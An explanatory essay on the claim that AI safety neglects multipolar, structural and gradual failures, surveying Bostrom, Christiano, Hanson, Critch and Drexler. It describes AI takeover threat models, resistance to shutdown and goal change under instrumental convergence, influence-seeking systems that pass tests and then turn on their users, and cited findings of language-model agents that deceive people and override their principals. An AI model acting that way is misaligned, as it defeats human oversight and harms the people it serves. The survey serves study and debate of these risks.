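# The Claim That AI Safety Neglects Multipolar, Structural and Gradual Failures

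## The single-takeover scenario and what critics say it leaves out

AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Part of it concerns catastrophe, meaning outcomes in which very large numbers of people die or humanity permanently loses its say over its own future. Much of the work on catastrophe starts from one scenario: a single AI system, more capable than any human and pursuing goals that nobody meant it to have, takes control of the world. (Many copies acting as one count as a single system for this purpose.)

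Some critics think this scenario takes up too much of the field's attention. In their view, AI could also cause a catastrophe through interactions among many systems, through competition that pushes firms and governments to give up human supervision, or through a slow change after which economies and states no longer need people. They think very few researchers study these routes.

The terms "alignment" and "oversight" come up constantly in this dispute. Alignment, in the narrow sense most technical researchers use, means making one AI system do what its developer or user wants. Forum authors also call this intent alignment or single-single alignment, though "single-system alignment" is the plainest name. Oversight means that people watch what a system does and can correct it or switch it off.

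### How one system could take over

Much of the argument goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defended two theses about highly intelligent AI agents in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to the first, the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so he sees no contradiction in a brilliant planner whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. The thesis is only about what is possible, and it leaves open how hard it would be in practice to give such a system goals that respect people. Bostrom guesses, though, that simple goals like calculating pi would be easier to build in than human-like ones.

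The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain things will usually help a system achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is. Bostrom lists five: continuing to exist, keeping the same final goal, becoming more intelligent, having better technology and having more resources. So the pi calculator has reason to gather as much computing hardware as it can, and to remove anything that might switch it off or change its goal. Bostrom notes that humans might be threats to it, and that they "certainly constitute physical resources". Good behaviour would be weak evidence of safety, because such a system could cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced more digits, and stop as soon as it expected more digits from getting rid of them.

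None of this amounts to a takeover. Many people want more resources and security but never come near to ruling the world, mostly because other people are about as capable as they are. The argument also needs a gap in power, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as a superiority sufficient for complete world domination. How much is sufficient depends on the rivals, so a technology that would have enabled world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

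An actor that used such a lead to stop everyone else from catching up would become a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A singleton can be good or bad, and could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly machine. Bostrom thinks that a singleton with good enough surveillance and security technology might last forever, which would make a misaligned one much worse than an ordinary disaster. In 2014 he wrote that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe". The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes this line in *Instrumental Convergence?* and then tests the reasoning with decision theory.

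The best-known recent restatement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The Astral Codex Ten review treats the basic case as a simple one. Developers do not understand how to give an AI specific goals and have so far added superficial tendencies to comply. AI is getting smarter quickly, and something smarter than humans could replace them, as humans replaced chimpanzees. Steven Adler's review adds that there is no second attempt. A failed spacecraft wastes a few years and hundreds of millions of dollars, while on the book's argument a failure to control superintelligence could kill every person on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares sketch one way this might happen, in which a virus causes hundreds of rare cancers and people turn to the AI for cures. According to The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the sketch is meant only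 to show that the smartest entity around would have many ways to win, including some that no human has thought of, and is not a prediction.

The argument is most open to criticism on the gap in power. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) opened an online discussion of it for a reading group on Bostrom's book. One participant offered the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men defeated empires of millions, as a real decisive strategic advantage. Others replied that disease and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of the Spanish success. Daniel Kokotajlo answered some years later that an AI could find local allies too. The discussion also included an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, who later led alignment research at OpenAI,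 pointed out that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold rise it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Short of that, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

Bostrom himself had acknowledged a related weakness in 2012. He wrote that an agent competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to grab resources, and that the possible presence of other superintelligences complicates the whole analysis "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

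### One power or several

An outcome is unipolar when one actor dominates and multipolar when several actors keep significant power. Copies of one AI pursuing the same goal count as a single actor, so a world dominated by a million of them is still unipolar.

Bostrom did write about the multipolar case. *Superintelligence 17*, another post from the reading group, summarises chapter 11 of his book, which considers a world with cheap machine substitutes for labour, little regulation and strong property rights. Wages there fall to around the price of the machines, perhaps below what a human needs to live on, while owners of capital receive all the income. The post also includes a remark that the book gives such outcomes little space, and that this probably does not reflect a broader consensus that a singleton is more likely or more important.

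Bostrom did not think a world of many independent powers would be safe either. His 2005 note lists dangerous arms races, a space-colonisation race that burns up common resources, and evolutionary pressures with dreadful outcomes. He counts these as reasons to favour a good singleton, since only a single top-level decision-maker may be able to solve them. His main worry about a singleton is that if it goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. It is therefore unfair to say that the founding texts overlooked multi-agent danger. The criticism applies better to what researchers chose to work on afterwards.

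### Christiano's two kinds of failure

An early departure from the takeover picture came from inside alignment research. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) said that failure will probably not look like the stereotype of a powerful, malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He described two other processes that he thought would be the most important problems if researchers fail to solve intent alignment.

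One process arises because trial and error works well for goals that people can measure over short periods. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whatever works. It has no comparable way to measure success at helping Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between raising someone's wealth on paper and raising their effective control over resources. Human institutions already lean towards the more measurable goal in each pair, and he expects machine learning to widen the gap.

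The damage then spreads through ordinary institutions. Companies pursue profit as a stand-in for value to customers, and as their methods get stronger, more of the profit comes from manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces drive down complaints, eventually by hiding their failures and suppressing the complaints. For a while people notice and fix the measures. But as the system grows more complex, the fixes become too hard for human reasoning, so people hand those over to trial and error as well, which also needs an easily measured target. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper" and expects no clear moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a time, and a state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

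The other process concerns what he calls influence-seeking patterns, a category that includes organisms, corrupt bureaucracies and companies obsessed with growth. Training a machine-learning system amounts to searching a huge number of policies, or ways of behaving, and keeping those that score well. If the search finds a policy that has a good model of its situation and tends to expand its own influence, that policy will score well too, because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Its designers cannot use the score to distinguish it from a policy that does what they intended.

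Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. One reason to expect it often is that a wide variety of goals could lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. On the other hand, training modifies policies gradually, so systems might come to do roughly the right thing before any of them is sophisticated enough to benefit from influence-seeking. Overall, he thinks it is very plausible that influence-seeking would arise by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would arise almost all of the time even with a concerted effort against it.

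Such patterns would be hard to remove, because any test for good behaviour also favours systems that merely look good on the test. The patterns would spread by being useful, in many places at once, until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. After that, they would have no further incentive to behave as intended. Christiano imagines the trigger as a war, a serious cyberattack or a natural disaster, in which a few systems fail, the failures make the shock worse, and more systems fail. In a quieter version, military leaders issue an order and nothing happens. One reviewer of *What failure looks like* described its second half as the classic "treacherous turn" (an AI that behaves well until it no longer has to) happening piecemeal across society instead of in one superintelligence.

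In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano later explained why people might be unable to reverse the process. He compared the AI systems to 100 billion employees to whom humans have delegated all their work. Together, the employees would be much more powerful than humans and could stop them from undoing the change, and almost none of the "people" doing anything in the world would want to undo it.

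Christiano's essay describes mechanisms but offers no measurements. He says that none of its concerns is new, and commenters complained that it was light on concrete detail. He also writes that if takeoff were fast enough, he would expect something closer to the caricature of a sudden takeover by one system, with the same basic problems occurring inside one AI lab. He keeps the field's usual remedy, alignment. A system that did what a voter wanted would help him think about his vote, and a system without influence-seeking tendencies would not turn on its users during a cyberattack. Christiano changes the number of systems and the speed of the disaster, but he still attributes the disaster to a failure of alignment, while some critics think it could happen even if alignment succeeded.

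### The charge as three claims

The critics' charge comes apart into three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false:

- (a) the share claim: routes to catastrophe other than a single takeover carry a large part of the total risk;
- (b) the transfer claim: work on making one system safe does not carry over to those routes;
- (c) the neglect claim: those routes receive little work.

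Suppose slow economic displacement carries half the risk, but well-aligned AI advisers would warn their users in time and help them organise against it. Critics would then be right that much of the risk lies outside the single-takeover scenario but wrong that the usual alignment research doesn't address it, and the right response would be more of that research. Or suppose the other routes need research that nobody is doing, but account for one per cent of the danger. Neglecting them would then be fairly sensible.

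The critics emphasise different claims. Robin Hanson, an economist whom *Superintelligence 17* describes as perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that multipolar outcomes are likelier, mostly argues for the negative half of the share claim, that a single takeover is much less likely than its proponents suppose. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, also supports the share claim, arguing that advanced AI will more naturally come as many bounded services than as one agent with its own goals. Andrew Critch makes all three claims in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) but emphasises the transfer claim, because aligning or shutting down particular systems or companies may not stop a competitive process in which others can take over each step. The Cooperative AI researchers, whose programme is set out in *Open Problems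 in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe and colleagues, 2020), mainly make the neglect claim, about research on how AI systems bargain, communicate and keep commitments. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make all three claims about a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, which they think could happen without a coordinated grab for power by any AI.

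Kulveit and colleagues call the risk "substantial", which is weaker than saying that it makes up a large share of the total, and they give no figure. They also say that methods of aligning individual systems are not sufficient. Critch likewise regards giving individual agents the right preferences and reducing competitive pressure as complementary, and arguably both necessary. Neither says that single-system alignment is useless, so refuting them on this point would require showing that it is enough, not just that it helps.

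Much of the testimony for neglect is impressionistic. Kulveit and colleagues write that misuse and abrupt takeover have motivated most of the work on existential risk from AI. Critch worried in 2021 that very few people thought technically about both existential risk and multi-agent processes, though he saw Dafoe's paper as a welcome exception. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the blogger Beren says that most discussion of AI has assumed a singleton, explicitly or implicitly, "at least up until recently". A forum post, *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, similarly complains that most forecasts of human-level AI within two to five years end in either close collaboration between the labs and government or the breakout of one system. All of these writers want more attention for the multipolar case, so their impressions need checking against counts of papers, people and money.

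The critics also disagree about how much danger there is in total. Hanson argues mostly that people fear takeover too much. If he is right, the overall risk is lower than the field believes, and some present safety work is premature or misdirected. Critch and Kulveit do not object to worrying about takeover, but they argue that the field has missed an additional danger, which makes the overall risk higher. Expecting a world of many AI systems does not settle this disagreement. The draft paper *The Polarity Problem* treats having several superintelligences as a protection, arguing that they are less likely than a single one to disempower humans. Critch also starts from several powers, but in his stories everyone dies without any single human or machine having caused it.

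## Economists on competition among many AI systems

Robin Hanson expects many AI systems and no single ruler, and his reasons come more from the economics of innovation than from anything about AI. He set them out at length in 2008, when he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that an AI too small and weak for most people to have heard of might suddenly improve itself and take over the world within a weekend, a scenario both men call "foom". Hanson's case against it has three steps:

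1. Most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, spread across many firms, industries and places.
2. So no single AI project is likely to jump far ahead of all the others.
3. So any one AI will operate among rivals of similar ability, under law and in markets, and these will limit the harm it can do.

Robin Hanson expects rapid change, with most of the world speeding up together. In *AI Risk Again* (2023), he wrote that the world economy will probably go through a transition of about a decade sometime in the next few centuries, most likely because of AI. Afterward it may double every few months, compared with about every fifteen years now.

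### Whether one project can leap ahead

Hanson grants that innovation sometimes comes in one big lump, as with nuclear weapons, so the question is whether AI is another exception. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* he proposed using citations to test this. Researchers had found that most fields have the same distribution of citations once each article's count is divided by the average for its field and year. If machine learning advanced in unusually large lumps, its citations should be unusually concentrated. Hanson expected they would not be.

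The test has two weaknesses. Hanson noted that citations might depend on an article's rank within its field and not on the size of its advance, though he thought this unlikely. If they did, every field would show the same curve, however lumpy its progress. Small advances can also combine to produce a sudden result. A commenter pointed out that the many improvements behind the first nuclear bomb added nothing to the yield until all of them were in place, and the yield then jumped from zero to 22 kilotons. Step 1 could therefore be true of research but not of what AI systems can do.

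Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, objects to judging AI risk by economic trends. In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) he asks whether dropping a 100-megaton bomb on New York would kill everyone on Earth. He would answer by working out what the explosion does, regardless of whether the result broke a trend in economic growth. He seems right that a trend is little guide to a new mechanism. But somebody still has to show that the mechanism exists, and Hanson complains that the case for foom rests on several unlikely assumptions supported only by logical possibility.

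Progress in 2025 and 2026 gives step 2 some support. Artificial Analysis, which scores models on a common index, had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra level at 53 points on 7 September 2026. By 29 September, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. A lead that changes within weeks is hard to turn into world domination. But only a few firms are at the front, and some are growing faster than Hanson's trends would suggest. According to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Anthropic tripled its revenue in one quarter of 2026, which is about 80-fold annualised. That cannot go on for long, because a firm with 30 billion dollars of revenue that kept tripling every quarter would pass the world's output, roughly 110 trillion, in under two years.

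AI that does AI research is the harder test. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation in February 2026, forecasts that automation will increase each leading lab's effective workforce from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, so the figure deserves some caution.

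Suppose, with invented numbers, that one lab is three months ahead when its AI starts to make research five times faster. When its rival reaches the same point three months later, the leader will have made fifteen months of progress at the old pace, so its lead will have grown from three months to fifteen. A shortage of computing power for experiments would shrink the effect, as would leaks or a faster rival. It's also unclear whether a fifteen-month lead is anywhere near a decisive advantage. Still, the quick turnover among leading labs has happened while humans did most of the research, so it is only modest evidence about what happens once AI does most of it.

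Hanson's claims about timing now look weaker. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said human-level AI was at least a century away. In a later debate with Shapira, excerpted in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, he said it was "not at all crazy" that people would still do some jobs better than AI in 2100. He measures progress by the share of jobs that AI can do more cheaply than people, which changes much more slowly than test scores. In 2023 he also said chatbots were especially unlike the systems people should fear, which would be self-improving, broadly able agents with hidden intentions. Labs now use AI to improve AI, and *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) cites recent evidence that agents built on language models pursue covert goals and deceive people.

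This affects Hanson's advice more than his forecast of many competing AIs. He compared early safety research to someone in the year 1500 trying to work out how to control twentieth-century weapons, and he said such work goes best when concrete systems are already in use. Such systems are now in use, so a reader could accept everything he says about innovation and still conclude that it is time to do the work.

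### Rivals, law and trade

Hanson thinks a sudden takeover needs several unlikely things to happen together. The project must keep its key innovation from rivals during the intelligence explosion. The system must be far smarter in nearly every important area, manage enormous internal coordination problems, and be an agent with its own plans. After careful testing, it must turn out to have goals almost entirely different from its owners', and nobody can notice in time to stop it.

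Shapira answers that superintelligence would itself let a system meet most of these conditions, since the system could build its own economy and would find it easy by comparison to coordinate itself. A commenter on his post pointed out that a system's later superintelligence can't explain why its owners missed its early growth. Another commenter suggested that they missed it because labs had no good measure of the dangerous qualities, no automatic cut-off during training, and many staff who didn't expect a sudden jump. That seems the better answer, because it relies only on ordinary carelessness.

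Without an intelligence explosion, Hanson expects something like present-day capitalism. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he writes that firms test their AIs thoroughly because testing is cheap and they are liable for damage, and that customers can go elsewhere. He expects the worst failures to resemble military coups or managers stealing from a company's owners. Where a failure could hurt outsiders more than the firm, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance. In *AI Risk Again*, he argues that even if the cost of keeping organisations under control doubled or quadrupled, biological humans would still have a rich future, so long as each venture was a small part of the world.

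The argument depends heavily on that last condition. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* Hanson defends it with the economics of "make or buy" decisions, in which a firm chooses whether to do a job itself or pay someone else. Firms keep work in-house when it needs tight coordination with their main decisions, or when a contract for it would be hard to write. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, which is why most scholars reject Marx's prediction that a few giants would run everything. Hanson adds that anyone worried about huge AI firms should oppose policies that favour size, such as patent pools and regulation with fixed compliance costs.

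The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho thinks AI could break this pattern. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he points out that a firm selling cloud-based AI can serve the whole world from one place, and that its product is an input to almost every kind of mental work. If the best systems keep requiring vast spending and secret know-how, a few companies could control much of the world's cognitive labour. He notes that this depends on how cheaply others can catch up. The quick turnover of leading models eases the worry that one firm will dominate, but does much less to ease the worry that four or five will.

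Law also works differently if the parties it is meant to restrain hold most of the power. Hanson accepts that a coalition of AIs might seize most assets and leave most humans dead, and he says any coalition might try this if it thought it briefly had a majority of force. He thinks people now hold back mainly because they fear punishment, and because they fear that a first seizure would make later ones easier, with the first winners as targets. These fears could also restrain AIs. But if AIs held most of the world's force, other AIs would have to do the restraining, and humans' safety would depend on AIs opposing one another.

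Hanson also makes an argument similar to Critch's. Safety researchers try to design systems whose values won't drift, and Hanson says this could stop drift worldwide only if there were one main AI. With many systems of similar ability, stopping drift would take strong global governance, which he does not expect soon. He treats this as evidence that the researchers expect a single dominant AI. His argument is also a version of the transfer claim, though he thinks the overall danger is small.

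### The rich child and the adviser

Hanson answered Christiano's 2019 essay on gradual failure with a different body of economics, the study of principals who pay agents to act for them. Because a principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, the agent can keep some extra benefit, called an agency rent. The principal then gets less than a perfectly faithful agent would deliver, a shortfall economists call agency failure.

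In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson expects both the losses and the gains from using agents to grow with AI, roughly in proportion to the work done. In a made-up example, an agent produces 100 of value and the principal loses 10 of it, while a more capable agent produces 200 and the principal loses 20. The principal's gain rises from 90 to 180. Hanson reads Christiano as predicting that losses will outgrow gains until people are much worse off than before, and he says he knows of no support for this in the research. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, the extreme case of a smart agent, and still typically find that agents earn modest rents.

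Hanson's example is a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He doubts that the child does worse on average by choosing a smarter adviser, or when the whole pool of advisers gets smarter, and suspects that the child does better.

Stuart Armstrong replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019) with examples of real child monarchs. Richard III, the "protector" of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and then probably had him killed. The ten-year-old Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator removed him. Armstrong argues that economists study agents in places where strong institutions punish serious betrayal, while agents in politics have often betrayed their principals completely because they could get away with it. The key question is whether institutions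 could still punish a powerful AI, and models that assume this do not help to answer it.

As one commenter objected, a few picked examples don't show how often advisers turn on their rulers. It would be more useful to compare how often advisers depose child rulers and adult ones. If the rates are the same, a wide gap in ability between principal and agent may not matter much. Nobody in the exchange had those figures. Still, Armstrong needs only to show that the models leave out the worst case, and one king killed by his advisers is enough to show that.

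For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched at length and asked specialists in contract theory, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Carlier and Davidson asked the economist Daniel Garrett about a hypothetical climate-control AI, loosely based on an example in a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The principal rewards cuts in carbon dioxide, expects the agent to use carbon capture, and does not think of a chemical reaction that would achieve the same cut and kill everyone. Garrett said such a model is easy to write, and that economists may ignore the case because its conclusion is so immediate. The lack of alarming results is therefore weak evidence about AI, since economists had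 hardly looked for them. In *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Naudé still listed existential risk among the subjects economists neglect, while calling it science fiction for now.

Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his scenario needs enormous rents, and he said it doesn't. He said that even ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer, and humans, who had been the only superpower, would have a competitor. He compared this to China's rise, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. People would lose their share of influence over the future, and could lose much more if there were a war.

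Hanson and Christiano disagree less than their exchange suggests. Hanson wrote that AIs might save, accumulate capital and eventually control most of it, and he called that a well-known concern separate from Christiano's. They differ over how bad that outcome would be, which studies of agency rents can't settle. Christiano considers a shrinking human share a serious loss in itself, while Hanson seems ready to accept it if AIs earn their position under the same rules as everyone else.

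Researchers could learn more about the size of the rents. Carlier and Davidson expect rents to rise if AI's tasks become more complex or harder to monitor, and to fall if many near-identical AIs bid for the same job. Hanson lists hidden information and agents who coordinate easily among the things that make agency harder, and copies of one model might coordinate very easily. His claim that smarter agents are no worse therefore depends heavily on its condition "all else equal".

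Carlier and Davidson accept Armstrong's objection that most models assume enforceable contracts, but add that if people couldn't enforce contracts with AIs, they would soon notice and stop using them. This reply covers failures that appear early and do little damage. It doesn't cover a system that behaves well until it no longer has to, or an economy that can't easily switch its systems off. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recommend studying contracts with gaps, which suits AI better because no developer can specify everything in advance. But where courts fill the gaps, they must still be able to bind the agent.

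There is a little direct evidence. S. Phelps, commenting under Hanson's essay, described a 2023 experiment with R. Ranson in which agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. The experiment shows that conflict between agent and principal exists in language models, but not whether the losses outgrow the gains.

### When pay falls to the cost of running a machine

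Competition among AIs should hold down their rents, but it also holds down the pay of anyone who competes with them. Hanson expects the AIs' own market wages to stay near subsistence, meaning the cost of their hardware and electricity, because they are easy to copy. The idea comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued around 1800 that population grows until wages fall to what people need to survive. Human populations take generations to grow, whereas a firm with the hardware can copy a program in minutes.

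Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz ask in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019) how to save humanity from a Malthusian fate if machines surpass human intelligence. They argue that, under plausible conditions, taxes could compensate the people who lose.

In a hypothetical with invented figures, a person earns 20 dollars an hour for a task and needs 40 dollars a day to live. An AI then becomes able to do the task equally well at a running cost of 0.50 dollars an hour. The first firm to use it might charge 15 dollars an hour, a rival with the same AI charges 10, and so on until the price is close to 0.50. No buyer will pay the person more than that, so an eight-hour day brings in about 4 dollars, and even working 24 hours would bring in only about 12.

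The missing 36 dollars a day has to come from somewhere other than work. That is 13,140 dollars a year, and at a 5% return a person would need about 263,000 dollars in assets to cover it. It could also come from a transfer. Buyers of the task now save 19.50 dollars an hour, or 156 a day, so they could pay the 36 and still be 120 better off, but nothing in the market makes them do so.

Hanson accepts this possibility. He divides the world into AIs, owners of AIs and of the things AIs need (such as energy, land and patents), and everyone else. Almost everyone today is in the last group, and in a sudden transition most of them could starve without enough charity. He prefers insurance to a basic income funded by local taxes, because the AI economy might be concentrated in a few places. The insurance would pay out only if AI suddenly took most jobs, and the money would come from a worldwide portfolio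 of the owners' assets.

A common reply to the wage argument is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. AI would specialise where its lead is largest and leave the rest to people. In the hypothetical, the most a buyer will pay a person per hour is

$$w = k \times c$$

where $c$ is the cost of an hour of AI time and $k$ is the number of AI hours needed to match one human hour. For the task above, $k$ is 1 and the wage is 0.50. If people move to a task where AI needs 16 hours to match one of theirs, they can earn 8 dollars. The principle does guarantee that people will look for the task with the highest $k$, and that some positive wage exists there. It does not guarantee that $k$ reaches 10, which is what a person needs to earn 5 dollars.

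Scarce hardware would protect wages for a while. If chips were so scarce that firms bid an hour of AI time up to 6 dollars, a person could earn 6 dollars an hour even at $k=1$. But AI owners would then make 5.50 dollars on every hour, so they would have good reason to build more machines until the price fell back towards 0.50 dollars. This protection lasts as long as chips, power or land limit construction. Cheaper goods would also help, but the cost of living in this example would have to fall by 90%, and AI owners may want the same land and energy that people need for food and housing. Shapira compares workers to horses, whose numbers stopped growing with the economy once people no longer used them for transport.

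Carvalho raises a different objection to the reply, that it treats human ability as fixed. If people expect AI to outcompete them, they may learn fewer skills and have fewer skilled people to learn from. Someone who earns 6 dollars at $k=12$ and loses a third of their productivity drops to $k=8$ and 4 dollars, which is less than they need, even if the AI doesn't improve. Hanson and others point out that fears of mass automation have come and gone since the 1930s. Carvalho answers that when industrial machines took over physical tasks, people moved to mental ones, and there may be no higher kind of work left to move to after that. He calls his worst case a tail risk and describes how it could happen, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is.

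Carvalho thinks that once owners no longer need workers, they will have no incentive to support a basic income. Hanson's insurance has an advantage here because it is a contract, but someone must still enforce it against the owners. People must also buy it beforehand, and Carvalho cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major effect on the workforce within twenty years, but only 28% expected it to affect their own job.

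## Drexler's case for AI as services rather than one agent

Hanson expects many AI systems, but each could still be an agent with its own long-range plans. Eric Drexler doubts that advanced AI has to be like that. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that researchers based their picture of future AI on the human mind, the one kind of intelligence they knew, and idealised it into a perfectly rational agent. He prefers to start from what AI developers make, which is mostly software that performs tasks.

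Drexler defines a service as software that performs a task and delivers a bounded result, using bounded resources in bounded time. His standard example is translation. Translating a chemistry book well takes knowledge of chemistry, and translating a novel well takes a good deal of knowledge about human motives. In principle, a translation system could know more about the world than any person and still do nothing except translate the next passage.

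Bostrom's pi-calculating AI has a reason to acquire more hardware because there are always more digits to find. A translation system has no such reason, since its job ends when the text is translated, and acquiring resources would only slow it down. Drexler bases this argument on Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, including a small one that is quickly completed. He therefore thinks instrumental convergence applies mainly to systems whose goals have no limit in scope or time.

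The model's full name is comprehensive AI services, where "comprehensive" means that the collection of services grows towards covering every task people can do, including building new services. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk he gave shortly before the report came out, Drexler (2018) said that this word takes the place of "general" in "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. He counts a self-driving car, which plans and acts, as an agent. In his model, agents are one kind of product among many, and technical progress doesn't depend on them.

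### General ability without a self-improving agent

The argument for this model goes in four steps:

1. If AI keeps advancing, it will automate or speed up all human tasks, a piece at a time.
2. AI research consists of human tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips.
3. So AI will speed up AI research, and the results will speed it up again.
4. One of those research tasks is building a new service on request. A collection of systems that can do this can take on any task, even if no single member of it can.

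The third step describes the same feedback that Yudkowsky worries about, and Drexler agrees that it could become explosively fast. But the improvement is in a body of technology that many tools and people work on, so no system has to rewrite itself. His examples from 2018 were modest. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, had already produced software that designed neural networks better than human designers. A senior person at DeepMind had told him that choosing the settings for a training run would always need human judgement, and DeepMind then published a method that did it better than people.

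Drexler also thinks a self-rewriting agent would be strictly harder to build than the services. By the time anybody could build one, services would already be doing what people wanted the agent to do, so people would have little incentive to build it.

Anyone who expects AI to take over all human work can easily accept the first three steps. The fourth is more doubtful, because it assumes developers can get broad ability by combining limited systems about as cheaply as they could by building one broad system. Most objections are to this assumption.

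### What a focus on agents hides

Drexler thinks the agent picture leads researchers to focus on what a powerful AI might choose to do, when human misuse of AI may be the harder problem. AI services could help criminals and hostile armies, disrupt markets, produce addictive entertainment, or help somebody build a dangerous agent. Because automated research moves quickly, he expects these ordinary harms to arrive sooner than people think.

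Drexler thinks that picturing AI as one agent also hides ways of making it safer. Developers may not understand what happens inside a service, but they can decide what information it receives, which other services it may call and how much computing power it gets. They can train a separate model to predict what people would think of an action, and have a planning system consult that model first. They can also set systems to compete, with some proposing plans and others looking for flaws. He argues that collusion among such systems is fragile if they differ in knowledge and role and don't remember earlier rounds.

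By 2023 Drexler was calling arrangements of this kind open agencies. In an open agency, AI systems have set roles: some propose, some criticise, people choose among the options, and agents with limited tasks carry out the choice. Looking back at his report that year, he described the reframing as "additive rather than subtractive". He said that he took the importance of agent-focused worries for granted, and that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily in a world of services, perhaps unavoidably. So Drexler allows that takeover could happen, but claims that the field put too much effort into one kind of system and missed both dangers and remedies elsewhere.

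### The buyer who just wants money

A commenter on Drexler's 2023 remarks gave probably the simplest reason to expect demand for open-ended agents. Even if services can supply everything the productive economy needs, someone who wants more money would pay a lot for a system that earns it unsupervised, by whatever means it finds.

Drexler's limits on a system's time horizon would cost this buyer money. Suppose the system can earn either $100 in each of two weeks, or $20 in the first and $300 in the second. If the buyer scores each week separately, the system takes the $100 each week and earns $200 instead of $320. The buyer can fix this by scoring it over a longer period, but each extension gives the system more reason to plan ahead and protect its position, which the limits were meant to prevent.

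Another of Drexler's fixes is to have the system list both plans with their expected returns and let the owner pick one. He expects people to hand over tactical decisions, where speed matters, and keep strategic ones, because strategy unfolds slowly, people can evaluate advice, and those in charge don't like giving up power. This works well for an owner who makes a few choices a week, but less well for one who makes thousands a day or has noticed that overruling the system usually loses money. In chess, a person working with a program was stronger than the program alone for about a decade, until the person's mistakes became the weak point.

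Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler over several months, applied the same thought to companies in Thinking Complete's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive. The separate systems then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, quite possibly with a goal like maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed with Ngo that this is dangerous, and considered it more relevant than the other threats. That is a big concession, because a company formed from services like this would have an open-ended goal after all.

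### Whether the parts add up to an agent

Drexler has a formal reply to the worry that a system of services is really a single agent. Economists call an agent rational if its choices are consistent enough to count as maximising a single measure, called utility. A group of rational agents need not meet this standard, because its members can compete and end up with results that none of them wanted. So the system need not pursue any one goal, even if every service in it is perfectly rational at its own job.

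A group of systems need not act as one agent, but this is limited reassurance because some groups do, especially when a manager directs them. Ngo expects AI services to need such a manager, a system that selects and combines other services for tasks nobody planned for. To do this well, it would need broad knowledge and the ability to supervise long-term plans. If it had goals of its own, the other services would be its tools. Ngo guessed that Drexler would split the manager into services too, which would raise the question of how much worse the split version performs.

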